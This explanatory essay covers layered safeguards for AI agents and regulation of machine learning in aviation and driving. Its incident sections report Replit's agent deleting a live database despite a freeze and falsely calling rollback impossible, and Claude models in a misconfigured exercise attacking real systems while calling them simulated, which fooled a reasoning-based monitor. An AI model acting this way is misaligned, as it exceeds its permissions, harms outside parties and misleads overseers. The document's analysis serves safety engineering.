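| Human approval | The gateway holds irreversible commands until a person approves them | Commands that look wrong to someone who knows the business | Plausible mistakes, and commands approved without a proper look |
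| Rollback | Staff restore an earlier state from backups and a log of changes | Permanent loss of data | Emails already sent, leaked data, and mistakes nobody notices |

A database can make a change provisionally, in what engineers call a transaction, and count the affected records before making the change final. The command check can therefore use the actual count instead of predicting what a command will do. If the limit is 100 records and the count is 40,000, the gateway cancels the transaction and the database stays as it was.

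A limit on each command is not enough. With 100,000 customers, an agent that deleted 100 records every second would empty the table in 17 minutes without exceeding that limit. A further limit of 500 records a day, with larger jobs sent to a person, caps the loss at 0.5% of customers a day, whatever commands the agent issues.

The gateway also has to decide which commands need approval, since an agent that misjudges a command may also misjudge whether it is reversible. The reviewer should see the command and the result of the trial run, not just the agent's summary. Requests have to be rare enough for people to read them. If the gateway sends 200 commands a day for review and one in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer will see about one harmful command in a five-day week, among a thousand. If it sends only the irreversible ones, the reviewer may see four commands a day. Even then, by the HSE's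 figure for human error, approval reduces the risk only about tenfold.

Backups need a password that neither the agent nor the gateway has, because an agent that can delete the backups can disable the rollback. Staff also have to practise restoring the backups, so that they don't try it for the first time in an emergency.

The layers are weakest against plausible mistakes. Suppose the agent merges the records of two customers who share a name and a street. It has permission to run the command, which changes only two records. The copy passes its tests, and the merge would look sensible to a reviewer. Nobody would think to restore the backup until one customer received the other's invoices. The layers' errors are correlated here, so multiplying their failure rates would greatly overstate the protection.

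Suppose 90% of harmful commands are gross errors and the other 10% are plausible mistakes. If the layers miss one in 1,000 of the gross errors and half of the plausible mistakes, 5.1% of harmful commands get through, which is only a twentyfold improvement. But nearly all the remaining errors are small, so the design limits the size of the damage much more effectively than it limits the number of mistakes.

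### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying out the tool. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Nothing enforced either restriction, so both depended on the agent following them.

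Conventional layers work well against this kind of failure. The command would have failed if the account had lacked deletion rights. Even if the account had those rights, a limit of 100 records would have cancelled a deletion of this size, and a trial run on a copy would have produced an empty table. A gateway that enforced approval would have held the command until Lemkin saw it.

Rollback worked, but the agent's messages had wrongly described it as impossible, according to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces. An owner who believed those messages might have given up on the data. The person in charge therefore needs a way to check and start the fallback without relying on the agent. The messages also attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results, but an explanation that a model generates afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the failure.

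Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. The separation matters most, because it protects production data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

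### A sealed environment that was connected to the internet

Separation works only if it is actually in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which it was not. Claude models were taking part in security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

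This was a common-cause failure, because a single false assumption had weakened several protections. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the filters that Anthropic builds into its released products. The instructions did not list which systems the models were allowed to attack, and they gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated ones.

The models encountered evidence that the systems were real, but Mythos 5's written reasoning kept describing them as simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

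Anthropic then tested which of its guards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. The cyberattack filter in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the filter in the company's programming tool would have blocked two. Another monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A guard in a self-driving car has the same weakness if it relies on the driving software's perception of the road.

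The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one from January 2026. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Before each exercise, a conventional program inside the environment could have tested the isolation by trying to reach outside servers, and the exercise would have started only if every attempt failed. This check would cover only the routes it tried, but it would not depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

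Isolation does not help when the task requires a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there.

### Safe models or safe use

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers and regulators to concentrate on using models safely instead of trying to make the models themselves safe. They call the alignment of opaque models, or getting them to behave as people intend, "an intractable problem". Developers train language models to suppress harmful outputs, but a model has huge numbers of very rare defects, so some will always remain, as they do in ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want regulators to judge the whole system in its intended use, and to encourage or require external monitors,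 partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms where the risk is high.

They concede that when a system does something only a language model can do, checking it will probably take more machine learning. Conventional software can check some of this work, such as mathematical proofs. For the rest, they call for research on AI checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor".

That requirement brings back much of the problem they want to avoid. Suppose an agent summarises a 200-page contract, and the company needs to know whether it left out an important clause. No conventional program can check this, so the checker has to be a model that understands contracts about as well as the agent does and isn't swayed by a persuasive but wrong summary. Somebody then has to show that this second model behaves well, using the same limited tests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*,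 for example, used a language model to find cheating in agents' records, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the model may have missed some cases.

Anthropic therefore treats secure infrastructure as one layer among several and wants its models to behave well when the other layers fail. Training can help. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, although the training situations were very different from those in the test. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the test score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. A developer could not have distinguished the two kinds of training by the test score alone.

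Evidence from the security incidents is also mixed. Anthropic found that more alignment training made models less likely to explain away inconvenient evidence in a test they had not trained on. But its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This improvement is uncertain because models may recognise a test, and the newer ones took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

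For critical uses, this evidence favours Bloomfield and Rushby's order of priorities. The rate of harmful actions fell by less than a factor of three with the newer models, whereas a working network barrier would have kept every model away from outside systems. But engineers can use a barrier only if the job does not require the access it blocks. The shop's database agent needs no internet access and no right to delete tables, so conventional layers can prevent the worst outcomes. An assistant that reads the web and sends email on its own needs the access that makes harm possible, so its safety depends far more on how the model behaves.

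An agent doesn't need to be as reliable when a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be useful with such review, but is unacceptable when it acts alone.

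## What evidence do regulators and standards accept?

Aviation and road-vehicle regulators do not approve a machine-learning component on its pass rate alone. They also ask what conditions it will operate in, whether the test data cover them, what happens when it fails, and how the operator will notice if it gets worse in service. Many of the rules are still drafts. The dates below for drafts from EASA (the European Union's aviation safety agency) and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE come from Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), EASA (2026) and EUROCAE's *WG-114*. The UN date comes from Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

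| Document | Field | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA special condition SC-AI-01 | Small aeroplanes | Final since April 2022 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Aviation | Guidance from 2024, not binding in itself |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | Draft rules. Comments closed in March, and a second proposal will follow |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Aviation | Draft. Comments closed on 12 August |
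| ARP6983/ED-324, from SAE and EUROCAE | Aviation | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety | Aviation | Policy plan from 2024, without detailed rules |
| UN rules on automated driving | Road vehicles | Adopted on 24 June 2026 |
| UL 4600, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Published, voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |

### Aviation starts with less critical jobs

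EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work with people and can act under their supervision, and level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. A landing system that steers while a pilot supervises would be level 2. Without a pilot, it would probably be level 3, which only the draft Issue 03 covers.

Aviation also ranks software by the harm its failure could cause: level A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major) or D (minor). Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that EASA will not at first accept learned components that include level A or B items. The first edition of ARP6983/ED-324 has the same limit because its committee could not agree on guidance for those levels. According to its 2025 slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*),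 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026.

Level C corresponds to the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁵ major failures per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 failure-free hours, compared with three billion for the catastrophic limit. Neither authority asks for such testing, because software levels determine how rigorously developers must work and don't set a failure rate. But the restriction confines learned components to functions where test results can provide meaningful evidence.

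EASA calls the evidence it expects **learning assurance**. Under EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), the special condition for small aeroplanes, applicants must meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. The second issue expands these objectives, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. A developer has to:

- define the operating boundary and show that the data represent all of it
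- measure performance on data kept separate from training
- calculate a limit on how much worse the component could perform on new inputs (a generalisation bound)
- show that small disturbances do not upset it
- show that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained
- give engineers and crews suitable explanations, and record data for investigations

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes a check that EASA suggests for the first item. Engineers divide each condition's range into intervals, which splits the space inside the boundary into a grid of cells, and count the data in each cell. The runway boundary that Dario and colleagues tested limited six quantities. With ten intervals for each, the grid would have a million cells, and their 6,410 training images would fall in less than 1% of them.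 Adding weather and light would multiply the number of cells again.

Code coverage, the conventional measure of how much of a program's code its tests have run, is useless for neural networks. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single image can produce 100% coverage.

The FAA works from individual applications. Its first example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is level D. Collins submitted the network's design and operating boundary, its data and training process, and its test results. The FAA then agreed on a way to show compliance under existing rules. It also limits initial approvals to models that do not keep learning in service.

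The two authorities give test results different weight. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft ARP6983/ED-324 focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for six properties of that model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes. The American approach therefore relies more on measurements, but applicants still have to show that the data cover the operating boundary.

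### Does a guard lower the burden on the component?

For conventional aircraft systems, the industry's guidelines let developers build one part to assurance level A and another to the lower level C if the two are independent and both must fail to cause a catastrophe. In principle, a level A guard could therefore allow a landing network to be built to level C.

EASA is stricter about learned components. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a component must meet the full demands of its assigned level even if it is only one part of a larger system. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the Collins network on that basis either. It is uncertain whether EASA would accept the split between levels A and C for a landing network. The developer would at least have to show that the network and guard fail independently, which is hard for the reasons given earlier.

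Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe a design that lowers the burden much further. It suits collision-avoidance software whose specification is a table with the correct advice for every listed combination of distance, angle and other measurements. The raw table for a full system needs hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. The design compresses the table in four steps:

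1. Train a small neural network to reproduce the table.
2. Run the network on every entry and note each wrong answer.
3. Store the correct answers for those entries in a lookup table.
4. In flight, consult the lookup table first, and use the network only if the situation is not in it.

In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97% of the entries. Including the lookup table, the horizontal system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original, and the vertical system was more than ten times smaller. A poor network needs a larger lookup table but does not make the answers less accurate.

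Christensen and colleagues consider statistical testing alone insufficient, so their check covers every entry in the table. But aircraft also fly at distances and angles between those listed, and the check proves nothing about these. Formal proofs for an earlier version of the design covered 304,000 continuous regions, under restricted conditions. The new study also uses simplified systems, and the full specifications are up to 10,000 times larger. The method can't be used for a runway detector, because nobody can list every possible photograph with its correct answer.

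In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) reasons similarly about AI tools that aviation organisations use. It proposes that a tool may need no qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on unverified output for a safety-related task, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk. Most guards on learned components check only part of the output, so they fall between these two cases.

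### Road vehicles need a safety case

The UN rules consist of a regulation for countries where authorities approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. Manufacturers must show that an automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what the proposal for the global regulation required:

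- a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks
- tests in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads
- a safety case for the complete driving task
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance figure. Test results are therefore evidence within the safety case, and the manufacturer must also justify relying on them. GlobalAutoRegs summarises draft guidance that includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. Because the safety case covers the whole driving system, a manufacturer can cite a guard in support of it, but only with evidence for both the guard and its fallback.

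The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, describes the UN rules on automated driving systems as the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

Three voluntary standards help manufacturers build a safety case. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the structure and content of a safety case for an autonomous product but sets no pass mark for driving performance. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur when nothing has broken, such as a radar ignoring a stationary lorry because designers set it to filter out roadside objects. Under this standard, engineers test known hazardous scenarios and search for others until the remaining risk meets their own stated criteria. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its data, training, evaluation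 and monitoring.

### A short assurance case for a shuttle

Suppose an airport runs ten driverless shuttles on a fenced track between its terminals. A learned component drives from camera images, and a separate limiter caps the speed at 10 m/s. The guard uses a laser scanner and no machine learning, and its fallback is to brake at 3 m/s². With the delays in the earlier braking example, the guard has to act when an obstacle is 23 metres away.

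The top claim is that a shuttle hits an obstacle that was visible from at least 23 metres no more than once in a million hours. Four subclaims support it:

| Part | Subclaim | Evidence before launch | Check in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The track is too slippery for 3 m/s² braking in at most one operating hour in 10,000 | Friction tests, weather records and a rule that stops service near freezing | A brake test every hour |
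| Component | It gives a command that would cause a collision at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 supervised hours without such a command | The number of justified guard interventions |
| Guard | It misses at most one such danger in 10,000 | Proof of the braking formula, verified code and 30,000 trials with test obstacles, without a miss | A daily trial with a test obstacle |
| Fallback | The brakes fail on at most one demand in 10,000 | Two separate brake circuits and the manufacturer's failure records | The response time of every emergency stop |

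A collision requires a dangerous command together with a missed danger, a brake failure or a slippery track. If these are independent, the expected rate is

10⁻³ × (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴) = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is about a third of the permitted rate. The wording of the top claim leaves out a person who climbs the fence and drops onto the track five metres ahead, so the operator needs another claim about the fence. If the operator is only 95% sure of each subclaim, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

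The assumption about grip is the most likely to fail. The operator can stop service near freezing, but oil, wet leaves or worn tyres can lengthen the braking distance on a warm day. If the track is too slippery in one hour in 100, the expected collision rate rises to about 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the permitted rate. The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because snow can affect both the cameras and the brakes. If the component gives dangerous commands ten times as often on a slippery track, the slippery-track part of the sum alone rises to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the entire permitted rate.

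### Measurements that show when the case is wrong

A **safety performance indicator** is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the operator has reason to think the claim is false. UL 4600 uses these indicators, and EASA's draft rules contain a similar requirement. EASA says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

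For the shuttles, the hourly brake test is an indicator for the claim about grip. If each shuttle runs 5,000 hours a year, the fleet performs 50,000 tests a year. The claim allows about five of those results to be below 3 m/s², and the operator could set the threshold at ten. If low results occur independently, a fleet that barely meets the claim has about a 3% chance of reaching the threshold. Ice affects every shuttle at once, so false alarms would be somewhat more common.

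If the track is really too slippery in one hour in 100, the fleet records ten low results in about 1,000 hours, or roughly a week. At that level of risk, a collision would happen only once every two years on average, so the indicator reveals the problem long before the accident record would.

Some claims need deliberate tests because the relevant events are rare. At one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, the fleet produces about 50 a year. If the guard missed one in 100 of these commands instead of one in 10,000, a miss would occur in ordinary service only about once every two years. If each shuttle were tested daily with an obstacle in front of it, a miss would occur about once every ten days, provided the test obstacles are as hard to detect as real ones.

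The operator should decide on the response before launch, since the pressure to keep running will be greatest once an indicator crosses its threshold. If a shuttle has one low brake test, the operator should stop it until staff have found the cause. After ten low tests, the operator should restrict the whole service, correct the claim and recalculate the risk. If the operator can count on only 1 m/s² of braking, for example, the shuttles must slow from 10 m/s to about 6 m/s to stop within the same 23 metres. They should not return to full speed until new evidence supports it.

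### Should the law set a number?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness but sets no maximum failure rate. Levy and Perl criticise AI regulation for lacking verifiable limits. They contrast it with aviation, citing the software standard DO-178 as evidence that complex systems can have quantitative safety thresholds. DO-178 is a weak example because it sets no failure rate for software.

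*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. If the law allowed the system to miss no more than one person in 10,000 under stated conditions, an independent laboratory could check this by running 30,000 trials without a failure. A numerical limit would also stop manufacturers from choosing their own meaning of "appropriate" and let buyers compare products.

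Ståhl and Romani worry mainly about a gap in the law. In May 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery and its AI safety components from the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the rules for machinery. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

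The case against a numerical legal limit is strongest when nobody can measure whether a system meets it. If the law required 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, developers would have to calculate their failure rate, and small changes in their assumptions about rare conditions could alter the result a thousandfold. A company with an optimistic model might then pass while one with a careful model failed. Even a measurable limit needs precisely defined test conditions, because the forklift's result depends on how far away the workers are, what they wear and how they are lit. If the law defines these conditions too narrowly, manufacturers may train their systems for the test.

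Regulators can avoid much of this problem by setting numerical limits only for events frequent enough to measure. For driverless taxis, they could limit injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's record is already large enough to check against such a limit. Deaths are much rarer, so regulators would still need a safety case for them. They could also limit how much reliability a company may claim for any one component, as British nuclear guidelines did for safety-critical software.
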